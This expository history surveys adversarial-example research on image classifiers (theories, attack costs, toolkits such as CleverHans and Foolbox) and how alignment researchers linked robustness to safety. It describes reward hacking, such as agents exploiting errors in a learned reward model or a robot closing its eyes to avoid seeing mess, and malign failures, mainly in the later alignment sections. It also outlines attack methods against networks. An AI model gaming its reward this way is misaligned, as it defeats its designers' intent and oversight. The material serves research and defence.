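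In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled several ImageNet networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong one of two labels more often than when the same perturbation was upside down, so noise alone does not explain the extra errors. With unlimited time, people generally still recognise the original object. The result suggests that perturbations that fool many networks contain some cues that human vision also uses, at least at a first glance.

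Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while standard ImageNet networks usually named the texture. Training on pictures whose textures were unreliable clues to the object made a network rely more on shape and made it more resistant to some kinds of image corruption. Texture is an example of a useful cue that networks weight differently from people, but the changes in these pictures were large and visible, so the experiment doesn't show that texture explains why tiny perturbations fool networks.

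### Features that share space

A newer theory attributes the perturbations to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Changing one feature then slightly changes others. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the "cat" signal rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although none of the 100 features has changed much.

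Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so their evidence that superposition causes fragility comes from the small networks.

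### Which theories fit together

The theories disagree most clearly about whether adversarial examples lie in small pockets or broad regions. Pockets cannot be the general explanation, because ordinary attacks find large regions that networks share. The pocket theory is consistent with the delicate, non-transferable perturbations that Nakkiran and Crawford's group produced, and perhaps with the hole in VGG-16's region.

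The linearity and non-robust feature explanations are compatible. Linearity explains how many faint changes add up to a large effect, while non-robust features explain why training makes networks sensitive to particular changes. Only the stronger claim, that attacks transfer because all networks approximate one linear classifier, conflicts with the gradients measured on ImageNet. Shared directions and matching boundaries describe transfer geometrically, and Ilyas and colleagues offer a reason for it.

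High-dimensional geometry is compatible with any of these causes, since it limits how robust an imperfect classifier can be, wherever its errors come from. Superposition is harder to reconcile with non-robust features. A perturbation that works only through accidental overlap need not contain anything useful about the target category, yet the networks trained on mislabelled pictures learned real categories. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network. Training that discourages fragile patterns might help with non-robust features, and storing features more separately might help with superposition.

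## Was robustness the easiest safety problem to study from outside?

Anyone with a downloaded classifier and a graphics card could find adversarial examples, so attacks on robustness were unusually easy to study outside a large laboratory. Defending networks took far more computation. At least two other safety problems could also be studied with the same downloads.

### Why researchers chose downloaded networks

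To study a failure, a researcher needs a system that fails, a way to make it fail and a way to detect the failure. A released ImageNet classifier came close to providing all three. Researchers could use its weights to compute the gradient, which showed how to change a picture to cause an error. The data set supplied the correct label, which remained correct after a faint perturbation because the picture still showed the same thing. Researchers could therefore count failures automatically by comparing the classifier's output with that label, and a sceptic with the same weights and pictures could expect to get the same count.

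Several groups wrote that they had picked their networks partly for convenience. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a network that performed close to the best of the time, and chose AlexNet because it was widely known and a trained network similar to it was "publicly available". The version they used, from Caffe, differed slightly from the original, and newer networks were more accurate, but they did not expect either difference to change their results much. Carlini and Wagner used the pre-trained Inception v3 "instead of training our own ImageNet model". Liu and colleagues wanted to compare transfer between similar designs with transfer between different ones, and could do so with five networks they downloaded, giving the addresses in footnotes.

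Researchers also chose the problem partly because it was convenient. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommends adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers can work on in the short term, but that is hard enough to need serious research.

### The cost of attacking and the cost of training

The table compares the time needed to attack a network with the time needed to train one.

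| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign attack on one picture, CaffeNet | One GTX 750 Ti card | 0.05 seconds |
| DeepFool attack on one picture, CaffeNet | One GTX 750 Ti card | 0.51 seconds |
| DeepFool attack on one picture, GoogLeNet | One GTX 750 Ti card | 0.80 seconds |
| Training AlexNet | Two GTX 580 cards | 5 to 6 days |
| Training one VGG network | Four Titan Black cards | 2 to 3 weeks |
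| Adversarial training of Inception v3 | 50 machines | About 150,000 training steps |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the attack times on a consumer graphics card. At those speeds, attacking CaffeNet on all 50,000 validation pictures would take one card about 42 minutes with the fast method, or about seven hours with DeepFool. For networks that classify handwritten digits, they ran DeepFool without a graphics card, on a 2015 MacBook Pro, in about a tenth of a second per digit.

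*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports that training a VGG network took two to three weeks on four GPUs. That is 56 to 84 days of work for a single GPU. *FireCaffe* (2015) reports that GoogLeNet could take weeks to train on one modern GPU, and names training time as a key obstacle to developing new networks.

Carlini and Wagner's attack took up to a few minutes per picture, but running hundreds of copies of the L2 version at once on one graphics card made it 10 to 100 times faster. Some attacks were infeasible even with the weights. One method they tested searches at each step for the best pair of input values to change. It works on images of digits, which have 784 values, but Inception v3 takes 268,203, which makes roughly 70 billion combinations per step, so Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing on every ImageNet picture.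 Their own L0 attack avoids that search, and made the model output a randomly chosen label by changing an average of 410 of the picture's 89,401 pixels.

Adversarial training took much more computation than any of these attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines, which together processed 1,600 pictures per step and about 240 million over the whole run, or roughly 185 passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. Simonyan and Zisserman had needed 74 passes for VGG. For most of Kurakin's run, half the pictures also needed a fresh one-step attack, and training on iterated examples would have taken even more computation.

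An outsider could test a published defence with far less compute than building a competing one required. The difference was especially large on ImageNet, because developing a defence usually means training several versions of it.

### Free attack software

By 2017 outsiders could use existing toolkits instead of programming the attacks themselves. The best-known, CleverHans, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answer from the questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) used the horse to illustrate how an algorithm can get the right answer for the wrong reason, and invited newcomers to try the library.

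Version 1.0.0 of the cleverhans library appeared in 2016. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version with 11 attacks and code for adversarial training. The attacks included L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and its iterated and momentum versions, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The library was free under the MIT licence and ran on TensorFlow.

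The developers also wanted results to be comparable, because high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was badly programmed. They promised to change the first part of the version number whenever they fixed a bug that affected benchmark results, so readers would know which published figures they could still compare.

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), at the University of Tübingen, presented an alternative called *Foolbox*. They wrote that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to one software framework. Foolbox offered more than 15 attacks, also under the MIT licence, and worked with six frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras. A user could apply the same attack to networks from different download collections without rewriting it.

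Foolbox measures robustness by the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Its version of the fast gradient sign method, for example, searches for the smallest step that changes the label instead of using a step size set by the user. Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. Foolbox could also combine the predictions of one network with the gradient of another, which let users run transfer attacks or attack a network that has no usable gradient.

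Other free packages covered different kinds of model. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists textfool, which replaces words in sentences with synonyms, and ALFASVMLib, which attacks a simpler type of classifier by flipping labels in its training data.

A model that withstood standard attacks was not necessarily robust, because a toolkit cannot contain an attack designed for each new defence. The defences that failed in 2018 showed this. Papernot and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that CleverHans could assure researchers that high accuracy on a benchmark means a robust model. Rauber and colleagues were more careful, and warned that attacks can fail and mislead people into believing that a model is robust.

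### What the other safety problems needed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five problems they considered ready for experiments and suggested how to start on each. Four of the five proposals involve an agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An agent needs an environment to act in, such as a video game or a simulated room.

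- **Side effects** are damage that an agent causes because its reward ignores it. The proposed experiment rewards an agent for moving a block in a room full of vases, without telling it to avoid them. The vases change position in every round, so it cannot memorise a safe path.
- **Reward hacking** could be tested in a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perception so that it appears to earn a high reward.
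- **Safe exploration** means learning without trying disastrous actions. Amodei and colleagues wanted a varied set of toy worlds containing dangers that a careful agent could predict.
- **Scalable oversight** means training a system when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often. In their simplest version, an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart but sees its reward in only 10% of rounds. In 1,000 rounds it would see 100 rewards. The method succeeds if the agent learns almost as fast as one that sees all 1,000.
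- **Distributional shift** is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets later. They suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard data set and checking whether it knows how reliable it is on noisy or accented speech.

The table compares what a first experiment on each problem required. The rows for adversarial examples and interpretability (the study of how a network reaches its answers) are based on the experiments on image classifiers.

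| Problem | Agent and environment | Human feedback | Could start with a released classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | No | No | Yes |
| Side effects | Yes | No | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No | No |
| Safe exploration | Yes | No | No |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Only in later, harder versions | No |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Interpretability | No | Often, to judge the results | Yes |

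Experiments with agents didn't necessarily require a large laboratory either. Balancing a pole takes little computation, and Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. But much of that work predated agents built from deep networks, and they noted that nobody had yet tried the risk-averse methods from it with such networks.

The larger obstacle was that researchers had to construct the failure before they could study it. Amodei and colleagues described earlier work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical, and thought that experiments designed to induce the problem would make it clearer. For side effects, researchers had not even settled on a measure. An agent penalised for every difference between a room's current and original states would try to stop other people from changing anything. The result also depends on how the software describes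 the room, since a spinning fan may count as never changing or as constantly changing.

A failure in a toy world may also reflect how the researcher built that world. This is less of a concern with an attack on VGG-16, because Oxford had trained the network to recognise photographs and had not designed it to fail.

### Other problems that released weights could serve

The first half of the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples is about interpretability. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers call each position in the list a unit. Earlier researchers had tried to find out what a unit detects by collecting the pictures that produce its highest values. Szegedy and colleagues did the same, then repeated it with random mixtures of units. If a layer outputs 2, 0 and 5, for example, its third unit has the value 5, and a mixture with weights 0.6, −0.5 and 0.6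 has the value 1.2 + 0 + 3 = 4.2.

On AlexNet, the pictures that scored highest on a random mixture of units seemed to have as much in common as those that scored highest on a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's output as a whole rather than in individual units. This experiment is even simpler than an attack because it needs no gradient, but readers have to judge its rows of pictures by eye, whereas they can tell whether an attack succeeded from the predicted label.

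Attacks could reveal how a network works. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating a pattern in a fooling image could raise a network's confidence. They took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of an object, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is even closer to studying attacks. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well on new kinds of input and to detect when it is performing badly. A researcher can test the second ability by giving a downloaded classifier pictures that fit none of its 1,000 categories and checking whether its confidence falls. The researcher already knows which pictures are unfamiliar, so no one has to judge the results by eye. The fooling images were a severe version of this test, and AlexNet failed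 it by assigning confident labels to meaningless patterns.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs was about as accessible to outsiders as finding adversarial examples. If robustness includes handling unusual inputs as well as hostile ones, it was probably the easiest safety problem for outsiders to study experimentally. Under a narrower definition that covers only adversarial examples, it tied with detecting unfamiliar inputs. Interpretability research needed no more equipment, but it lacked an equally clear measure of success.

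### Small networks and large companies

Much of the early research didn't depend on downloaded ImageNet classifiers. Liu and colleagues noted in 2016 that most studies of transfer had used small data sets, and Kurakin and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on defences had too. Researchers could train a classifier for handwritten digits themselves, which let them control its design, training data and random starting point.

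Carlini and Wagner had a further reason to train their own networks, because they wanted to match those used by the inventors of defensive distillation. They copied the original designs and training methods, and tested the defence only on digits and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network reached only 80% accuracy when the best networks reached 95%, but a better network would have made the comparison with the original work less exact.

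Large companies were also involved from the start. The table covers seven of the main papers from 2013 to 2016.

| Paper | Authors' institutions | ImageNet networks | Trained for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Google, New York University, University of Montreal, Facebook | AlexNet | Digit classifiers |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Google | GoogLeNet | Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
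| Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | University of Wyoming, Cornell University | AlexNet replica, downloaded | Classifiers with an extra category for fooling images |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2015 | École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne | CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, pre-trained | Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Inception v3, pre-trained | Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
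| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, University of California, Berkeley | Five networks, downloaded | None |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Google Brain, OpenAI | Inception v3 | Inception v3, with and without adversarial training |

Google researchers helped discover adversarial examples in deep networks, invented the fast gradient sign method and first applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They had little need for publicly downloadable models. Szegedy's co-authors included Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors. The team also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images. They trained a simple car detector on the network's output and altered pictures of cars until the detector no longer recognised them.

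All four papers written entirely at universities used ImageNet networks that someone else had trained. Two of them introduced attacks that became standard tools, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a third gave the first thorough measurements of transfer on ImageNet. Outsiders soon produced some of the field's most important methods, although they did not start it.

The division between insiders and outsiders was not sharp. The CleverHans report has 26 authors from 17 institutions, including Kansas State University, the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and the Cooper Union, a small college in New York. Eight list Google Brain, and three of those also list a university. Papernot, who led the project from Pennsylvania State University, had a Google fellowship. The list also includes Jonas Rauber, who developed the rival Foolbox library, and the researchers who led the work on the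 momentum and random-resizing attacks.

### What downloads made possible and what they made cheaper

Universities could train ImageNet classifiers themselves. Oxford had trained VGG on one machine with four graphics cards. *Theano-based Large-Scale Visual Recognition with Multiple GPUs* (2014) describes an AlexNet retrained on a machine with three cards, with a top-1 error of 42.6%, within half a percentage point of Caffe's version. Nguyen and colleagues also trained new ImageNet networks to test the extra category. Researchers attacking a single network of this size could therefore manage without a download, though it saved them days or weeks of computing and the work of setting up the training.

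Downloading saved more computing time as the number of networks in a study grew. Without downloads, a group reproducing the transfer study by Liu and colleagues would have had to train all five networks itself, and VGG-16 alone would have occupied four GPUs for weeks. This was possible, but few groups would have used that much computing time just to obtain networks to attack.

Sharing weights also let other groups check particular results, which they could not have done with computing power alone. A group could repeat the general experiment on its own network, but an adversarial image made for one network may not fool another, even one of the same design. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of their fooling images received at least 99.99% confidence from two separately trained networks, while others fooled only the network on which they had evolved.

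This mattered most for defences, where outsiders often had to test someone else's claim. With adversarial logit pairing, for example, they could break the released networks but could not test the unreleased network that had produced the published accuracy figure.

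## What alignment researchers of the time said about adversarial examples

Between 2016 and early 2019, researchers interested in both adversarial examples and alignment gave two main reasons to connect them. Some argued that a system pursuing a learned goal could exploit the same kind of error that an attacker exploits. Some also hoped that methods for preventing one kind of failure would help prevent the other. Some researchers worked in both fields, but this is weaker evidence of a connection, since one person can work on two unrelated problems.

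### Attacks without an attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, focuses on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Its five problems exclude attacks because they are deliberate. The paper mentions attacks near the end under "Security", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness.

Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples in connection with reward hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for leaving an office clean. Nobody can write a formula for "clean", so the designers might train a neural network to judge it. Amodei and colleagues warned that such networks can be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples", and cited the 2013 and 2014 papers on altered images. If the network scores some inputs far too high, the robot can earn reward by producing those inputs, even if no malicious person is involved.

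The two situations look alike when written as optimisation problems:

attacker: choose the perturbation δ that maximises the classifier's score for a wrong label on x + δ

agent: choose the actions that maximise the reward network's score for the result

Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans. The reward network scores nearly all of them correctly, between 0 and 1, but gives ten worthless plans a score of 10. A tester who tries plans at random will probably never find one of those ten, but an agent that picks the plan with the highest score will always choose one.

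Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy for reward hacking. They also proposed a reward system that looks for situations the agent rates highly and people rate poorly, which is similar in form to adversarial training. But they stressed that resistance to adversarial examples would prevent only some reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes. The network would be right that no mess is visible, so making it more robust would not help.

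### Goodfellow's argument for robustness first

In December 2017, Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, turned the shared mechanism into a claim about priorities. Speaking at a workshop on alignment at the NIPS conference, he argued that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. His argument runs roughly as follows:

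1. Alignment means learning and respecting human preferences. An image classifier already does a simple version of this, because it learns how people prefer to categorise pictures.
2. Researchers increasingly train agents on human demonstrations, human feedback or a learned model of what people prefer. This makes training an agent more like training a classifier.
3. An agent that maximises a learned reward puts the reward model in the same situation as a classifier under attack.
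4. Classifiers under attack fail often, and are often more confident in these errors than in their correct answers on ordinary pictures.

Many safety proposals depend on an agent recognising when it is unsure, for example so that it lets people correct it. An agent that is confidently wrong would not do this, so a safety plan built on such models would fail, however sensible its overall design.

Goodfellow also considered having a system produce things that resemble what people have liked before, instead of maximising human approval. He thought this was easier but still unreliable. His example was an image generator that had learned to produce cats with floating symbols, presumably because many of its training pictures had captions.

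He included the "if" in his claim deliberately, because he did not think alignment was the only route to safety, or necessarily the best one. People disagree about values, some have bad values, and they can cooperate without sharing all of them. He suggested that simpler principles, such as having little impact or taking only reversible actions, might be easier to build in than a model of human preferences.

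The argument depends mostly on its third step, which holds only if the agent can produce the inputs on which the reward model fails. An attacker with a picture file can set all 150,528 pixel values, but a cleaning robot can change what its camera sees only by moving itself or other things. The printed and 3D-printed attacks show that physical changes can fool a classifier, but people designed those changes using the network's gradients.

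Goodfellow partly anticipated this objection. He said adversarial examples within a fixed L-infinity budget are "not the real problem", and that alignment researchers should study the inputs that reward-maximising agents will visit. By this standard, most work on ImageNet classifiers addressed a substitute for the problem, as did the two defences he presented: thermometer encoding, which changes how a network represents pixel values, and ensemble adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in early 2018 that thermometer encoding relied on gradient masking.

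*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* later made the argument more broadly, about any learned system that helps train or check another.

### Looser and more hopeful versions

OpenAI had made a less specific claim in a February 2017 post, writing that adversarial examples provide "traction on AI safety". Its reasoning was that people usually associate AI safety with agents far more intelligent than humans, while adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms behave in ways their designers do not intend. This is true, but any error shows the same thing, including the portrait labelled a seat belt. The post also calls adversarial examples an aspect of security.

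The post's examples include agents as well as classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) had shown in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* that small perturbations to what an agent sees can make it perform much worse. In the video game Pong, a perturbation could make an agent move its paddle down when it should move up. These experiments show that an outsider can sabotage an agent through its inputs, but they do not test whether an agent will exploit errors in its own reward, as the argument about alignment requires.

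DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) was more hopeful about image classifiers than Goodfellow, who had used the same kind of network as a warning. The proposal assumes that a system can learn what its users intend accurately enough, and it cites as support that deep networks had learned concepts nobody can define formally, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The two positions are compatible, because accuracy on ordinary photographs supports the assumption only while nothing is searching for errors.

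### Specification or robustness

DeepMind's researchers also classified safety problems, including adversarial examples. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., November 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for agents. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures whether the agent behaved as intended. If the two differ, the environment tests specification, and if they are the same, it tests robustness.

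Leike and colleagues counted adversaries, along with changes in the environment, as robustness problems rather than specification problems. In a specification problem, the agent's reward leaves out something its designers care about. For example, an agent might earn 10 points for reaching a goal, while a hidden score also deducts 5 for breaking a vase on the way. If the reward and the hidden score agree but the agent fails because the room has changed since training, the problem is robustness.

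In September 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind announced Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). Assurance covers people's ability to monitor and control a system while it is running.

An attack on an ImageNet classifier is a robustness problem under either scheme, because everyone agrees on the right label and the classifier fails to give it. A learned reward is harder to categorize because it can involve both kinds of problem. If the reward network overrates a worthless plan, the network has a robustness problem, since it fails to reproduce people's judgement on that input. The agent that chooses the plan has a specification problem, since it correctly optimizes the reward it was given, but that reward is wrong. The argument for a shared mechanism depends on this overlap.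 Robustness research could help with specification when a learned model supplies the goal, but not when people wrote down the wrong goal themselves.

### Knowing when to ask

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the long-term risks of AI, listed eight research topics. Two of them concern how a classifier should treat unusual inputs.

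One problem Taylor and colleagues discussed is inductive ambiguity identification, which means recognising when the training data do not settle the answer. They illustrated it with an old story about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet from American tanks. The pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for clarification. Taylor and colleagues cited the papers on adversarial examples and fooling images as evidence that neural networks are too confident to do this.

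They discussed a method called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows":

1. Keep every model that fits the labels seen so far.
2. When a new input arrives, compare the models' answers.
3. If the answers agree closely, give that answer. Otherwise, ask a person.
4. Discard the models that the person's answer rules out.

Given a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, a model based on brightness classifies the tank as Soviet, and a model based on shape classifies it as American. The system requests the correct label, which is American, and discards the brightness model. Under certain conditions, including that the collection of models contains a correct one, the system will make only a limited number of requests and no serious mistakes. Efficient versions existed only for very simple kinds of model, much simpler than an ImageNet network.

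Transfer suggests another difficulty for systems that ask for guidance when the networks in a collection disagree. If every network gave an adversarial example the same wrong label, there would be no disagreement to trigger a request.

MIRI's other topic on unusual inputs was conservative concepts, which exclude strange examples even if they technically qualify. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor imagined a system whose task is to make a sandwich. A toxic or extremely small sandwich is still a sandwich. A conservative classifier would not accept a toxic one, though it would also wrongly reject some good sandwiches.

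Taylor used the panda labelled a gibbon as an existing example of such an edge case. She expected edge cases to become more common and more dangerous as systems search through solutions that people would never consider. With both the toxic sandwich and the altered panda, a search finds something that scores well but that nobody wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the sandwich fits the literal concept, while the panda is not a gibbon in any sense.

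### Guarantees for the worst case

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that would seem extreme for ordinary machine learning, such as a system that eventually makes "zero significant mistakes". In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because one failure could do irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of ensuring acceptable behaviour in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that systems built with current methods might prove impossible to align.

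Christiano saw three possible approaches, two of which came directly from research on adversarial examples. The first was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a system do something catastrophic. The second was verification, which means proving that no such input exists. The third was to look inside the network to understand when it might fail.

Adversarial training cannot show that the adversary has found every failure. If the first failure takes two seconds to find and each one after it takes twice as long as the one before, the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. Verification avoids this problem but needs a precise definition of a catastrophe, which is about as hard to write as a definition of a clean office.

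Christiano was also less interested in ordinary errors, such as a classifier labeling a panda a gibbon, than in malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do something actively harmful. The methods might carry over to malign failures, but success on ImageNet would not show that they do.

In September 2018, Paul Christiano and five Google Brain researchers proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). They wanted models that "never make confident mistakes", whether because of an attack or by accident. Models had to tell birds from bicycles, but could abstain.

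- Attackers would have the model's code and weights, and could submit any picture, with no limit on how much they changed it.
- An attack would succeed if human judges unanimously saw a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse.
- A model could abstain on every attack, but it had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly.
- The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize money.

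These rules removed the perturbation budget that Goodfellow had called "not the real problem", and brought the task closer to what MIRI wanted. Abstaining in the contest plays the same role as asking a person does in KWIK. But the contest relied on people recognising every failure, which they may not be able to do with a more capable system. Taylor's example was a program that writes stories, where plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect. Christiano hoped to avoid the problem by making the overseer smarter than the system it checks.

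### People and money

Several people worked on both alignment and adversarial examples. Like Christiano, Dan Mané and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and also wrote about adversarial examples. Mané helped design the toaster patch, and Steinhardt worked on defences that come with a mathematical proof. Amodei and colleagues thanked Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. Catherine Olsson of Google Brain commented on drafts of Goodfellow's alignment talk and co-wrote the contest proposal.

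Krakovna, an author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also covered the attacks in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017), a conference report that the Future of Life Institute republished. She described printed attacks, transfer and the sabotage of game-playing agents. She thought attackers were still ahead but that defenders were starting to catch up. The failed defences of 2018 showed that this was optimistic. She treated the subject as a security problem, and worried about cars that fail to recognise pedestrians rather than about agents with the wrong goals.

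There is less evidence of shared funding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gave Christiano a grant that supported his work on *Concrete Problems*. The grant is evidence that an alignment funder paid for a paper that discusses adversarial examples, but not that it paid for research on attacks. Goodfellow and most of his co-authors on the contest proposal worked for Google.

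The overlap shows that some alignment researchers took adversarial examples seriously, but most research on defences was motivated by security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cited 70 papers that present resistance to restricted perturbations as a way to make models more secure. Goodfellow gave a second talk at NIPS 2017, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, at a workshop on security. Both talks use the same timeline, which traces the subject back to spam filters.

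### The case against small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that those papers had much to do with security either. Most defences assume that the attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face such a limit. The table lists their examples, from the tightest restriction to the loosest.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
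|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | Walking past guards and a face-recognition system that looks for banned people |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

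People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about the altered stop signs that many papers cite as a threat. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind.

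They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on such pictures.

A defence that withstands small perturbations may fail against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry's defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated L-infinity limit. When they left each digit intact but changed the background without limit, the defence failed every time. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts.

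This criticism undermines the assumption of a small perturbation budget, because an agent seeking reward has no particular reason to keep its changes faint. It does not refute the argument for a shared mechanism. Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and Amodei and colleagues had already listed the same law as a source of reward hacking.

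### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with parts of it and said so in the text. His co-authors suggested that a classifier should be easier to attack if it gets a larger share of possible inputs wrong. He replied that the ease of attack usually depends on how easily an attacker can find the errors. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each picture, a negligible share of all possible inputs, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it.

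He also thought that the value of a defence depends on how often attacks occur. If p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · accuracy on ordinary inputs + p · accuracy under attack

Suppose an undefended model scores 78% on ordinary inputs and 1% under attack, and a defended one scores 76% and 28%. The defence loses 2 points on ordinary inputs and gains 27 under attack. If p is the share of inputs that are attacked, the defence is worthwhile when 27p is greater than 2(1 − p), or when p is above about 7%. The paper gives a similar threshold, 7.1%, for adversarial logit pairing, but that figure is based on a ten-step attack that proved too weak a test.

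The formula also shows why robustness might matter more for alignment than for ordinary security. If Goodfellow was right that maximising a reward amounts to attacking the reward model, p could be close to 1 for a system that constantly searches for higher reward. A large loss of ordinary accuracy might then be worth accepting.

Goodfellow defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might later help security. According to the paper, in 2014 he, Shlens and Szegedy intended the perturbation budget as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions relied on training directly against the budget and did not seem to carry over.

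### A research problem or a threat

Olsson (2019) argued in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* that people were confusing two reasons to study adversarial examples, as an unsolved research problem and as a real-world threat. Imperceptible perturbations can be an important research problem even if no criminal would use them. She thought machine-learning experts usually understood this but journalists and policy specialists often missed it. Nicholas Carlini made a similar point in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, about a picture of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole. The error threatens nobody, but he thought it pointed to something fundamental about machine learning.

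Olsson borrowed her distinction from alignment research, where Abram Demski of MIRI had written about whether to treat the theory of agents as an intellectual puzzle or as a means to an end. She observed that researchers in his field and those studying adversarial examples had run into similar confusion when they tried to justify the importance of their work. This similarity does not show that either field's results would help the other.

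Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was less sure that the experts agreed with her. He noted that many papers introduce new kinds of adversarial example without explaining why they matter as a research problem. He suggested that the researchers might privately see their work as addressing a research problem, but describe a real-world threat because they think reviewers expect one.

Another comment under Olsson's post returned to Goodhart's Law. The commenter understood the danger of optimising an imperfect measure, but did not see how small perturbations were connected to it beyond "general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning". In his talk, Goodfellow had suggested a connection through agents that maximise a learned reward. Testing that connection requires giving an agent such a reward and checking whether it finds the reward's errors by itself.

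## Later experiments that test the link to alignment

Goodfellow's 2017 argument implied that an agent trained on a learned reward would find the reward's errors without an attacker's help. Researchers could test this at scale once companies began training language models on learned rewards. Other experiments tested the hopes that more capable systems would also be more robust and that adversarial training could prevent rare but disastrous failures.

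### Optimising against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of taking this training too far.

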